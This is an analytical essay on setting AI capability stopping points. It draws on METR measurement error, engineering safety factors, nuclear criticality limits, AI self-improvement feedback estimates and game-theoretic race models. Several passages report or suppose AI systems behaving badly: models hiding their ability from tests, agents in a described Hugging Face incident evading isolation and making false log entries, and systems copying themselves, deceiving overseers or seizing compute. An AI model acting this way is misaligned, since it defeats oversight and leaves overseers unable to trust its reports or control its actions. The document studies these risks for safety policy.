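METR's time horizons show how large the measurement error can be. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives an estimate of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval that reaches 729 minutes, 2.3 times the estimate. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate rose by 55 percent for GPT-5 and fell by 57 percent for one version of GPT-4. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the enlarged set as nearly saturated, meaning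 that the best models can do most of its tasks.

A measurement error equally likely to go either way does not always require a lower stopping level. In the running example, the expected payoff falls equally fast on both sides of level 3, so the state should still aim for 3. If the threshold instead lies between 4 and 6, going too far reduces the expected payoff much more than stopping short does, so an error of up to one unit either way lowers the best aim from 4 to about 3.5.

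If an error always goes in the same direction, the safety margin has to cover all of it. When tests consistently show a model to be half a unit weaker than it is, the state has to aim half a unit lower. Tests could underestimate a model because it hides its ability, or because the software around it fails to bring that ability out. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with its old testing software than with its new one.

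The error in the estimated threshold is the hardest to reduce. A developer can improve a capability test by adding longer tasks and timing more people on its tasks, but no test has located a danger threshold.

### Progress as a stopping distance

AI development continues while a state waits for the next test, interprets the results, decides on a halt and enforces it. Suppose 120 days pass between the last test that shows a model safely below the limit and an effective halt: 60 days until the next test, 14 for the test itself, 16 for a decision and 30 for enforcement. METR says one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks. The other figures are assumptions, and there is little experience to show how long enforcement would take.

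If time horizons double every d days, they grow by a factor of 2^(120/d) during the 120-day delay. The doubling times below are METR's estimates from January 2026, and the 40-hour limit is only an illustration. To keep time horizons within that limit, the state should order a halt as soon as a test shows a time horizon above the figure in the last column.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 120 days | Test result that should trigger a halt |
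|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.5-fold | 26 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.9-fold | 21 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 2.5-fold | 16 hours |

If either of the two slower trends holds, the state would have to act on a measurement above 16 hours, where METR does not trust its current tasks.

The same buffer protects less when progress speeds up. A state that orders a halt when time horizons reach 20 hours has a twofold buffer below the 40-hour limit. After another 120 days, time horizons reach about 31 hours on the slowest trend and 38 hours on the middle one, but 51 hours on the fastest, which exceeds the limit.

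If each doubling of the time horizon counted as one unit on the example's capability scale, a state that waited until level 3 to start this process would stop at 3.6 on the slowest trend and about 4.35 on the fastest. Its risk of crossing the threshold would be 36 percent on the slowest trend and over 43 percent on the fastest, instead of the planned 30 percent. To stop at 3, it would have to start at a test result of about 2.4 on the slowest trend or about 1.65 on the fastest.

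Drivers avoid the problem of a fixed distance by measuring the gap in time. Clausen and Cantwell discuss the rule of staying at least three seconds behind the car in front, which means 60 meters at 20 meters per second and 90 meters at 30 meters per second. A state could likewise set its buffer at 120 days of progress and recalculate it whenever the pace changes.

The state could also shorten the total delay to 90 days by testing every 30 days instead of every 60. On the fastest trend, growth during the delay would then fall from 2.5-fold to about 2-fold, and the state could wait until time horizons reached 20 hours instead of 16. For a government that wants to give up as little progress as possible, more frequent testing may be the easiest way to shrink the buffer, provided the tests remain accurate.

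The doubling times are uncertain. The interval around the 131-day estimate runs from 107 to 161 days, which implies 1.7-fold to 2.2-fold growth during the delay. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days instead of 89. In March 2026, after publishing all these figures, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations. A forum post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, predicts that progress will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. If a state relied on that forecast and progress did not slow as predicted, its buffer would be too small.

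A trend also smooths over the jumps that come with each new model. METR added o3 to its results in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, 112 days later. GPT-5's time horizon was 1.8 times as long as o3's on the current tasks and 1.5 times as long on the older ones. Both increases are close to what the trends predict for 112 days, but time horizons could grow much more during a state's delay if it included two large releases.

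Measurement error and progress can also combine. Toxicologists multiply their safety factors, dividing a dose, for example, by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals and by another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. A state that did the same would multiply 2.3 for measurement error by 2.5 for progress, a combined factor of almost 6, and would have to order a halt at about 7 hours to be fairly confident of staying below 40. This may be too cautious, since it assumes that the worst measurement error coincides with the fastest progress. But the combined factor doesn't cover doubt about the threshold, which the state must already have allowed for when it chose the 40-hour limit.

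### Margins without a record of failures

The main objection to borrowing safety factors from engineering is that engineers learned them partly from failures. The civil engineer Galambos says they evolved from the successes and failures of past structures and from research on how structures behave. There is no such record for loss of control over AI, and the first case might be irreversible. So nobody can use past disasters to show that a buffer of 2 is better than one of 1.1 or 20.

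Engineers' record is less complete than the objection implies. *Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* notes that most structures never collapse, so their reserves of strength are generally unknown. Engineers may know that a safety factor has worked without knowing how large it needed to be. But they can study some collapses and a long history of structures that stayed up under known loads.

Engineers also use margins for structures that nobody has built before. For launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft, NASA's standard practice is to build a separate copy of the structure and load it to the full design factor, which for metal structures is 1.4 times the largest load expected in flight. If the copy breaks, engineers learn where the design was weak and no one is hurt. For other spacecraft and scientific instruments, they may test the structure that will fly, but if it is metal they load it to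 only 1.2 times the expected load so that the test does not damage it.

Engineers cannot skip testing just by using a larger safety factor. NASA wants additional reasons to trust an untested metal structure, such as a simple design, close similarity to a structure that passed its tests, or successful tests of the parts hardest to analyze. US aviation rules require a special factor for any part with an uncertain critical design value, according to the eCFR. A NASA project that cannot meet a required factor must justify the exception with a written risk assessment, and later missions may not cite the exception as a precedent.

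The reply shows that a margin can be useful without a history of failures in the same design. But it gives AI developers only limited help, because they cannot safely test a copy of a system past the danger threshold. A powerful system might escape during the test and cause the disaster the test was meant to prevent. Developers can test individual safeguards on weaker models, much as NASA tests difficult parts separately. They can also compare a new model with its predecessor, although the comparison is less informative when the new model is much more capable.

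NASA's factors also apply only when engineers have defined the expected loads well and know how their materials behave. AI developers know much less about what their systems will face and how those systems will respond. NASA's reasoning therefore supports a larger buffer and smaller jumps between models, but it does not determine how large the buffer should be.

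## Nuclear criticality limits and self-sustaining AI improvement

Nuclear engineers can measure how close they are to a threshold while they are still below it. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. If k is below 1, the material is subcritical and a chain reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the material is critical and the reaction sustains itself. If k is above 1, the reaction grows.

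A subcritical reaction can still produce a lot if something keeps restarting it. Suppose a steady source causes 100 splits in each generation and k is 0.8. Those 100 splits cause 80 more, which cause 64, and so on. Once the chains have had time to build up, the total settles at 500 splits per generation, five times the source. In general, the multiple is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 / (1 − k)

The formula appears in DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, part of a training handbook from the US Department of Energy.

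| k | Total output as a multiple of the source | Generations to reach 90 percent of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 230 |

Small changes in k matter much more when k is near 1. An increase from 0.5 to 0.55 raises output by about a tenth, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. Output also takes longer to settle as k rises, so someone who measures too early will underestimate k.

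### Finding the critical point from below

Operators can use output as a warning sign because it depends on the distance to the critical point. In an example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, a detector's count about doubles, from 42 to 83 neutrons per second, when k rises from 0.9901 to 0.9950 and its distance to 1 falls by about half.

Operators plot the inverse of the neutron count, which falls to zero as the reactor becomes critical, and extend the line to estimate where that will happen. The count itself is awkward to plot because it rises toward infinity, so no particular value marks the critical point. Operators usually don't know the strength of the neutron source, so they divide the starting count by the current count, as DOE explains.

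The first three columns of the table come from a DOE worked example. Control rods absorb neutrons, so k rises as operators pull them out. The last column extends a straight line through the two most recent points.

| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Counts per second | Starting count divided by current count | Predicted critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.91 | 22.0 |
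| 4 | 67 | 0.75 | 13.2 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.58 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.42 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.26 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.10 | 13.2 |

By 4 inches of withdrawal, the operators know that the reactor will become critical at about 13 inches, and they still have two-thirds of the way to go. But their first prediction was 22 inches, which is far too high, because the first inches of withdrawal have little effect on k and so the line starts out too flat.

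A traditional rule for such approaches limits each step to half the predicted remaining distance. At 2 inches, the predicted distance is 20 inches, so the rule allows a move of 10 inches, to 12, which is about an inch short of the true critical point. An operator who trusted the first prediction and stopped just short of 22 inches would have gone far past it. The rule works as long as the predicted distance is less than twice the true distance. Here the true distance was about 11 inches, so the rule would have worked only narrowly. Moving 2 inches at a time, as in the DOE example, is safer. Operators also let the count level off before they calculate the next step, since a count taken too early makes the critical point look further away.

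### The upper subcritical limit

A fuel factory or a storage pool has no reason to approach the critical point. Engineers usually calculate k with a computer model and have to allow for errors in the calculation. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Notice of Availability of Draft Interim Staff Guidance Document* (2006) explains how to set an upper subcritical limit, the highest calculated k that a plant may accept.

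Engineers first test the model on laboratory experiments that were critical, so the true k was 1. Suppose the model gives an average k of 0.994 for experiments similar to the plant, so its bias is −0.006, and the uncertainty in this bias is 0.009. The engineers then subtract 0.006, 0.009 and an administrative margin, commonly 0.05, from 1.

| Step | k |
|---|---|
| Critical point | 1.000 |
| Subtract the bias | 0.994 |
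| Subtract the uncertainty in the bias | 0.985 |
| Subtract the administrative margin | 0.935 |

If the model gives 0.921 for a storage tank, with an uncertainty of 0.005, the tank passes because the total, 0.926, is below the limit of 0.935. If the model gives 0.933 for the same tank when it is flooded, the total is 0.938 and the engineers have to change the design. They have to consider flooding even if nobody expects it. Clarity, Marshall and colleagues (2025) write in *Determination of Bias and Bias Uncertainty for Criticality Safety Computational Methods* that an evaluation must demonstrate that operations stay subcritical under both normal and credible abnormal conditions.

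This arithmetic follows an American Nuclear Society standard, ANSI/ANS-8.17, which lists twelve sources of uncertainty, from manufacturing tolerances to the use of experiments that differ from the plant. The administrative margin covers errors nobody has identified. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission considers a margin of 0.05 generally acceptable for typical plants that handle low-enriched uranium, provided that the engineers have tested their model properly. Operators must justify a smaller margin, and the draft allows none below 0.02. The underlying nuclear data are accurate only to about 1 or 2 percent, and past software errors have changed the calculated k by about as much.

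Two of the commission's rules allow for unknown errors. If the model's results for the experiments are too high on average, the plant cannot use this to justify a higher limit, because an error that nobody understands might not be there in the next calculation. The commission also does not accept a statistical argument for a particular administrative margin, since statistics can cover only the errors that the analyst has included. Hansson gives the same reason for putting lifeboats on a ship that almost certainly won't sink.

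The guidance also warns that a low k does not make a plant safe. Dry uranium oxide powder in a storage vessel may be far below critical, but water alone could make it critical, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium more easily. Natural uranium in ordinary water may have a k close to 1 but can never exceed it. A regulator therefore has to ask what k is now, what could change it, and how easily.

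### Double contingency and two accidents

To guard against such changes, criticality engineers follow the double contingency principle. A plant's design should make a criticality accident impossible unless at least two unlikely, independent changes occur at the same time. For the powder, these might be a flood in the building and a broken seal on the vessel.

The low chance of two failures happening together depends mostly on their being independent. If each has a yearly chance of one in 1,000 and they are independent, both happen in the same year about once in a million years. If the first failure causes the second a tenth of the time, the chance rises a hundredfold, to about one in 10,000.

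On May 21, 1946, at Los Alamos, the physicist Louis Slotin was showing colleagues how a plutonium core approached criticality as he lowered a beryllium shell over it. The shell reflected neutrons back into the core, and the only barrier keeping it from closing was the blade of a screwdriver he held. The screwdriver slipped, the shell closed, and the core became supercritical in a fraction of a second. Slotin pulled the shell away but died nine days later. He had a good warning sign, because instruments in the room were counting neutrons, but only his hand limited the size of the next step.

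On September 30, 1999, three workers at a fuel plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution of enriched uranium. The approved process kept each batch small and used a tall, narrow vessel, from which many neutrons escape before they can split uranium atoms. To save time, the workers mixed the uranium in steel buckets and poured it into a wide tank with a limit of 2.4 kilograms of uranium. They had poured in about 16 kilograms, nearly seven times the limit, when a chain reaction began. It continued for about 20 hours, and two of the workers died.

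The plant's two safeguards, a mass limit and a safe vessel, both depended on the same people following the same procedure, so one shortcut removed both. The workers went well past the limit before anything happened, and without a neutron count they could not tell from the earlier batches how near they were to criticality.

### Delayed neutrons

Operators regularly run reactors at the critical point, and sometimes slightly above it. They can do this because about 0.65 percent of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge late, on average several seconds after the atom splits.

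Without delayed neutrons, a water-cooled reactor would be nearly impossible to control. A prompt neutron causes the next split within about a ten-thousandth of a second. If k were 1.001 and every neutron were prompt, power would grow about 22,000-fold in one second. In a real reactor at that level, prompt neutrons alone cannot sustain the reaction, so its growth depends on the delayed ones. Power then takes about a minute to grow 2.7-fold, which gives operators and automatic systems time to insert the rods.

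The protection from delayed neutrons ends when k passes about 1.0065. Prompt neutrons can then sustain the reaction on their own, and power rises faster than any person can respond, as happened when Slotin's core passed this point.

### AI feedback as a multiplication factor

AI systems now write code, run experiments and help design their successors. If each improvement leads to further improvements, AI research has something like a multiplication factor too. In a 2025 report for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson measure its strength with r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient provides twice the effort, each doubling leads to r further doublings. Progress speeds up if r is above 1 and tapers off if it is below.

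AI does not yet do all the research, so a measure for today has to include how much a better model helps with research. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score.

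In the self-improvement loop, a model that is one point more capable raises research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, so that they need less computing power to reach a given capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that 1 percent more effort eventually gives 1 percent more efficiency. They also estimate that a 15 percent gain in efficiency adds about one more point of capability. The loop therefore sustains itself if one point raises research effort by at least 15 percent.

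To estimate k, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Even if that were true, and AI had given no benefit at the start, productivity would have risen by about 9 percent per point. Each point of capability would then lead to about 0.56 of a further point, which is the estimate of k. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

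A slightly modified version of the neutron source formula also applies here. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if outside inputs grow steadily and the strength of the loop stays constant, long-run progress is 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would be without feedback from AI. The table gives the results for different productivity gains over the same 16 points. The two lower figures are the ends of the range in a METR survey of technical workers that they cite.

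| Productivity gain from AI | Implied k | Long-run pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | 0.14 | 1.2 times |
| 2-fold | 0.28 | 1.4 times |
| 4-fold | 0.56 | 2.3 times |
| 11.7-fold | 1.00 | No limit |

Anthropic's own figures also seem to put k well below 1. In September 2026, it said that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. But in its August Risk Report, it said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). If the speed has less than doubled, then 1/(1 − k) is less than 2 and k is below 0.5. On this reading, AI research is as comfortably below criticality as a lump of uranium whose neutron output is less than twice that of its source.

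### Why the low reading is unsafe

The formula describes output after it has settled, and AI research has had little time to settle. After one generation beyond the source, output is 1 + k times the source, which is less than double for any k below 1. With a k of 0.9, output after four generations, counting the source as the first, is 3.4 times the source instead of the eventual 10. An observer who assumed that output had settled would calculate a k of 0.71. Neutron generations are so short that reactor operators can wait for output to settle. In AI research, a generation may take months. If each took half a year, a process with a k of 0.9 would need 11 years to reach 90 percent of its final output, and k would almost certainly change long before then.

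The same lag can hide the crossing itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for AI research as

χ · a / σ

where a is how much a gain in capability raises later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. But in his model they cannot grow faster than the length of the cycle allows. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of half a year, a small gain takes at least 1.9 years to double. During much of that time, a self-sustaining process would look like ordinary progress. Rapid progress also doesn't prove that the number is above 1, since more staff and chips can produce it without any feedback.

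An average over 16 points can also be misleading about the latest models. If the fourfold gain is real but one of its two doublings came with the last four points, k for those four points would be about 1.13. Cunningham and colleagues do not report such a jump, but they think the benefit per point has probably been increasing.

Their other inputs are just as uncertain. They assume algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but also cite an estimate of tenfold growth. The higher figure would raise k from 0.56 to 1.18 if nothing else changed. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has therefore been growing faster than they assume, each unit of effort has produced less progress and k is lower. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they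 cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Bottlenecks hold k down, but some of them could disappear quickly. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much of Anthropic's code that human review has become the constraint. If writing code is half of all research work and AI does it ten times as fast, the whole process is only 1.8 times as fast. If AI also made reviewing ten times as fast, and writing and reviewing together made up 80 percent of the work, the process would be 3.6 times as fast. The dry powder has the same weakness, because one change could raise its low k a great deal.

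Anthropic also produced these figures itself. It used its own models to judge how much of the work Claude leads, and it based the fourfold gain on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. Such estimates can be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential 2025 study that found that AI slowed programmers down. They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, so errors of this kind may make k look larger than it is. The 26 percent figure is not an estimate of k, because Claude might lead work that nobody would otherwise have done, or a small part of the work might produce most of the progress.

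Laboratories that each have a k below 1 can have a combined k above 1 if they learn from one another. If an improvement at one of two similar laboratories leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and 0.4 at the other, each laboratory is subcritical on its own, but k for the pair is 1.1. Burtsev finds the same effect in a scenario where three research groups share their advances freely. Criticality engineers know this problem well, because two containers of uranium that are safe apart may be critical side by side. To know k, a government would have to measure it across all the laboratories that learn from one another, including foreign ones.

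### Disagreement over where the loop leads

Some researchers expect losses to keep the loop weak. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that friction grows as companies add computing power and agents, so progress will look more linear than exponential. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible causes, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments. AI may also get much better at problems whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, but remain poor at choosing which problems to work on.

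*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more worrying result because it includes more feedback loops. Better AI raises economic output, and some of that output pays for further research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other research lead to explosive growth within six years. A state that measured only the software loop would miss part of this feedback.

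Even if k never reaches 1, progress could be very fast. *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a calculation from the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, in which r is 0.7. In that calculation, the first year after full automation still brings 3.5 years of progress, with no growth in computing power.

A self-sustaining phase might also end by itself. In Burtsev's weakest self-sustaining scenario, the reproduction number k starts at 0.75, rises slightly above 1 as AI's contributions reach new models more reliably, and falls again as research gets harder. This brief episode, together with the feedback before and after it, shortens the time to human-level AI from 24 years to about 13, and the time to a much stronger level from 96 years to about 25. Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. In a scenario like this, a government that saw k fall back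 below 1 would probably have little reason to relax, because the capability gained in the meantime would remain.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The most serious difference is that AI has no benchmark experiments. Nuclear engineers can correct their models because laboratories have built hundreds of critical arrangements under controlled conditions. Nobody has knowingly run an AI research loop at a k of 1. Developers could try it on a small scale by letting AI improve the training of small models with a fixed amount of computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that many algorithmic advances help large models more than small ones, so the results might not apply at larger scales. NRC guidance says that engineers should add experiments if they have to extend their data by more than 10 percent, whereas the largest AI models use many thousands of times as much computing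 power as a small test model.

Neutrons also follow laws that physicists have measured to within a few percent. The corresponding quantities for AI are partly guesses, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence about how much a better model adds to research effort. If the true k could be twice the estimate, a state that wanted to stay subcritical would have to keep its estimate below 0.5, even before subtracting an administrative margin. The estimate of 0.56 is above that limit. No one could therefore certify AI research as subcritical by nuclear standards, though this does not show that it is close to sustaining itself.

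It might still be possible to measure k, at least roughly. The equivalent of the inverse count is the pace of research without AI divided by the pace with it, which falls toward zero as k approaches 1. But a reactor's neutron source stays constant while the rods move, whereas the equivalent inputs to AI research are growing. The staff of the leading companies has grown two- or threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so research may speed up because of these inputs rather than a higher k. The ratio also depends on how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, which nobody observes.

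A company could fill part of this gap with an experiment that gives its newest model to randomly chosen research teams and leaves the others with the previous one. If the new model was one point better and raised research effort by 8 percent, k would be about 0.5 under the assumptions of Cunningham and colleagues. If the next model raised effort by 12 percent per point, k would be about 0.8. Two such results would be enough for a first extrapolation to the critical point, although the rod example shows how wrong a first extrapolation can be. The experiment would not measure how quickly better research turns into better models, so a state would still need the company's data on training and spending.

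Independent barriers are possible for AI, but they take more effort than they seem to. A company might count a system that isolates its agents and a system that records their actions as two barriers. In the Hugging Face incident, however, agents got around their isolation and also made minor false entries in their records, weakening both. Two barriers are more likely to be independent if different organizations control them and they work in different ways. For example, a company might limit what its research agents may change, while the data center operator could cut their computing power without the company's consent.

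AI research also has delays, since training a model, testing it and building data centers all take time. In Burtsev's model, these delays limit how fast a self-sustaining process can grow, much as delayed neutrons do in a reactor. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a cycle of half a year, a gain takes at least ten months to double, but with a cycle of one month it could take only about seven weeks. The neutron delay in a reactor is fixed, but developers have strong reasons to shorten their development cycle, and AI could help them do it. Some improvements, such as better software around an existing model, do not require a new training run. If these quick improvements could sustain themselves, most of the protection from slow training would disappear, as the protection from delayed neutrons does when prompt neutrons alone can sustain a reactor's chain reaction.

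Several nuclear practices would be useful even if AI had no measurable equivalent of k, the neutron multiplication factor. A developer can limit its next step to half the distance to the predicted danger point, wait for the effects of that step to appear, and then make a new prediction. It can also keep a fixed margin for unknown errors and not shrink it in response to a favorable result that nobody can explain. A regulator can ask which two unlikely failures would have to occur before an accident, and whether a single decision could cause both. But these practices cannot locate the critical point, and if the estimate of it is badly wrong, a step of half the predicted distance may still be too large.

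### Self-sustaining improvement and loss of control

Even a perfect measurement of k would not locate the danger threshold. A working power reactor is critical all the time while its operators remain in control. AI progress could likewise sustain itself while people could still inspect and correct each new model or switch off the computers. If the acceleration were confined to narrow skills such as optimizing code, it might not produce a system that could escape.

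Humans could also lose control of AI while k is low. A system might be able to copy itself, deceive its overseers or seize computing power without helping much to build its successor. It could have reached that level through human research and more chips alone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted outside their instructions when the best available estimate of k was well below 1. A rule that only limited AI's role in AI research would not have prevented the attack.

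A rising k is still a reason to stop earlier, because more progress happens between the decision to halt and the halt itself. Suppose capability would advance by one unit a year without feedback from AI, a halt takes four months to take effect, and the state wants to end up at level 3. The table shows the case where the feedback has reached its full effect.

| k | Units of progress per year | Progress during the four months | Level at which to order the halt |
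|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3.33 | Below 0 |

If k were 0.9, the state would overshoot level 3 even if it ordered the halt at level 0. It would have to shorten the four-month delay, for example by preparing the order and the means of enforcement in advance, or keep k from rising that far. Limits on using AI in AI research could therefore make a capability limit easier to enforce, even though self-sustaining improvement and loss of control are different.

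## How a rival's pace shrinks the buffer

A state with L = 4 and no rival stops at level 3. If a rival is advancing at the same speed, the state may fall behind by stopping there. AI executives describe the same difficulty. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

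Fudenberg and Koh start from these remarks. In their model, two developers advance at the same speed until they choose to stop, and a developer that has stopped cannot start again. Each sees immediately when the other stops. The danger depends only on the frontier, the level of whichever developer is ahead, so a developer that is behind adds no risk.

To include a rival in the running example, let each state's benefit be

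x + m · (x − y)

where x is its own level, y is the rival's level, and m is the weight it puts on being ahead. If m is 1, a lead of one unit is worth as much as one unit of capability. If m is 0, the state does not care how far its rival has come. A disaster still costs each state its whole benefit and a further 4, whichever of them causes it.

### The floor and the race ceiling

Suppose first that the rival is stuck at level 0. Each unit of capability then brings the state 1 + m units of benefit, and it stops when the expected loss per unit has risen to the same amount. This happens at

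5 − L / (2(1 + m))

Fudenberg and Koh call a developer in this position a monopolist. They prove that the frontier gets at least this far in every equilibrium, meaning every pair of plans in which neither side would change its own plan given the other's.

Now suppose the rival is level with the state and about to stop. The next unit still brings 1 + m, but the state has no lead to lose, so only x + L is at stake. It stops at

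(10(1 + m) − L) / (2 + m)

This is the race ceiling, the furthest that rivals who see each other perfectly will push the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh describe it as the choice of a firm that keeps wrongly believing that its rival is about to stop. The firm expects each step to give it a lead, but the rival always takes the same step.

| Weight on being ahead (m) | Floor | Race ceiling | Risk at the ceiling | Safety buffer at the ceiling | Each state's expected payoff at the ceiling |
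|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 30% | 2 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 4 | 5.33 | 53% | −0.33 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.33 | 6.5 | 65% | −1.5 | −0.3 |

The buffer reaches zero when m is 0.8, and at m = 1 the ceiling lies beyond the best estimate of the threshold. At m = 2, both states would be better off if neither had ever developed AI. If the two states decided together, they would stop at 3 whatever the value of m, because one state's lead cancels out the other's lag.

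A closer rival makes continuing more attractive, mainly because the state has less to lose. The table shows a state at level 4 with m = 1.

| Rival's level | Benefit so far plus L | Gain per unit of advance | Expected loss per unit of advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.33 |

The state should stop if its rival is at 0, because another step would put a valuable lead at risk. The same step is worth the risk if the rival is level with it, since the state then has no lead to protect.

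### Why neither state stops early

At the ceiling, either state can end the race by stopping. The other sees this and stops too, because even a lead over a stopped rival no longer justifies the risk. This argument assumes that each state sees the other's stop at once and trusts the other to respond to its own. If news is delayed or the states distrust each other, the frontier can move past the ceiling.

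When one state stops below the ceiling, the other keeps racing. With m = 1, for example, a state whose rival has stopped at 3 does best to continue to 4.75.

| Outcome | Risk | Payoff of the state that stops first | Payoff of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop at 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One stops at 3, the other at 4.75 | 48% | −1.2 | 1.5 |
| Both stop at 5.33 | 53% | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Both states prefer the first outcome to the last, but each can gain by continuing after the other stops. The state that stops first cannot restart, so it is worse off than if a pause were reversible.

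Fudenberg and Koh show that when the ceiling is above zero and finite, the developers either stop together at the ceiling or stop at different levels below it. In the running example with m = 1, they stop together at the ceiling. If one state stopped slightly early, at level 5, its rival would continue to 5.25, and the first state's expected payoff would be 0.2 instead of 0.4.

### What the lead is worth

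In Fudenberg and Koh's main example, each firm gets a share of a prize that grows with its own capability at a rate β. The number γ measures how strongly a lead raises its share. With γ = 1, a firm that is one unit ahead gets 73 percent. The hazard rate starts at λ and grows at a rate κ, and the race ceiling is

(1/κ) · ln[(β + γ/2) / λ]

The earlier example without competition had β = 0.3, λ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, and ended at 1.01 with a 22 percent risk. The paper does not state the following figures, which are calculated from the model. With γ = 1 and the other values unchanged, the ceiling is ln(4)/0.4, or about 3.47, where the risk is 78 percent, and the floor is about 1.91, where the risk is 44 percent.

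As the contest gets fiercer, the floor rises at first and then falls, because a developer far ahead of a rival stuck at zero already has nearly the whole prize. The ceiling keeps rising, because developers that are level with each other always have more share to win.

Other kinds of competition matter much less. In another of the paper's examples, two firms sell the same product and better technology cuts their costs. With a constant hazard rate of 0.5, the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling is 0.59, so the risk is about a quarter at either level. A rival can even greatly reduce a developer's payoff without changing when the developer stops. If the rival's progress cuts that payoff by a fifth at every level, the gain from the next step and the amount at stake both shrink by a fifth, and the floor and ceiling coincide. Competition pushes the frontier outward when a small lead is worth a lot compared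 with what the developer already has.

### Races that nobody can stop

Older models leave out the choice to stop. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete and one of them always builds the AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

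When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. If the lead is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4 and runs a 60 percent risk of disaster. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its own safety to 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. If it holds back, it has a 40 percent chance of an outcome worth 0.5, so its expected payoff is also 0.2 and it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were any safer, the second team would do better by overtaking. Halving the lead raises the risk to 80 percent, and teams that are level take no precautions.

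Armstrong and colleagues also find that knowledge of capabilities can increase the danger. If capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and e is 1, two teams that know each other's capabilities run an average risk of 67 percent, versus 50 percent if neither knows even its own. Observation helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model because developers can respond to a rival's stop by stopping too, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose only once and can only learn how close the race is.

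Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a bleaker result. Two states decide whether to deploy a very powerful AI first. Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe. If it is safe, the first state to deploy it gains 20 and the other gains nothing. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 100, and deploying reduces the deployer's payoff by 10. The expected payoff is then 16 − 20 − 10, or −14, from deploying first and −20 from letting the rival deploy. Each state therefore deploys, even though it expects a loss.

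In this example, a state wants to go first once the AI is worth 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only above 37.5. Tan calls the gap between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the upper value would rise to 262.5 and the lower would stay at 12.5. The loss does not deter either state from going first because each suffers it whether it leads or follows.

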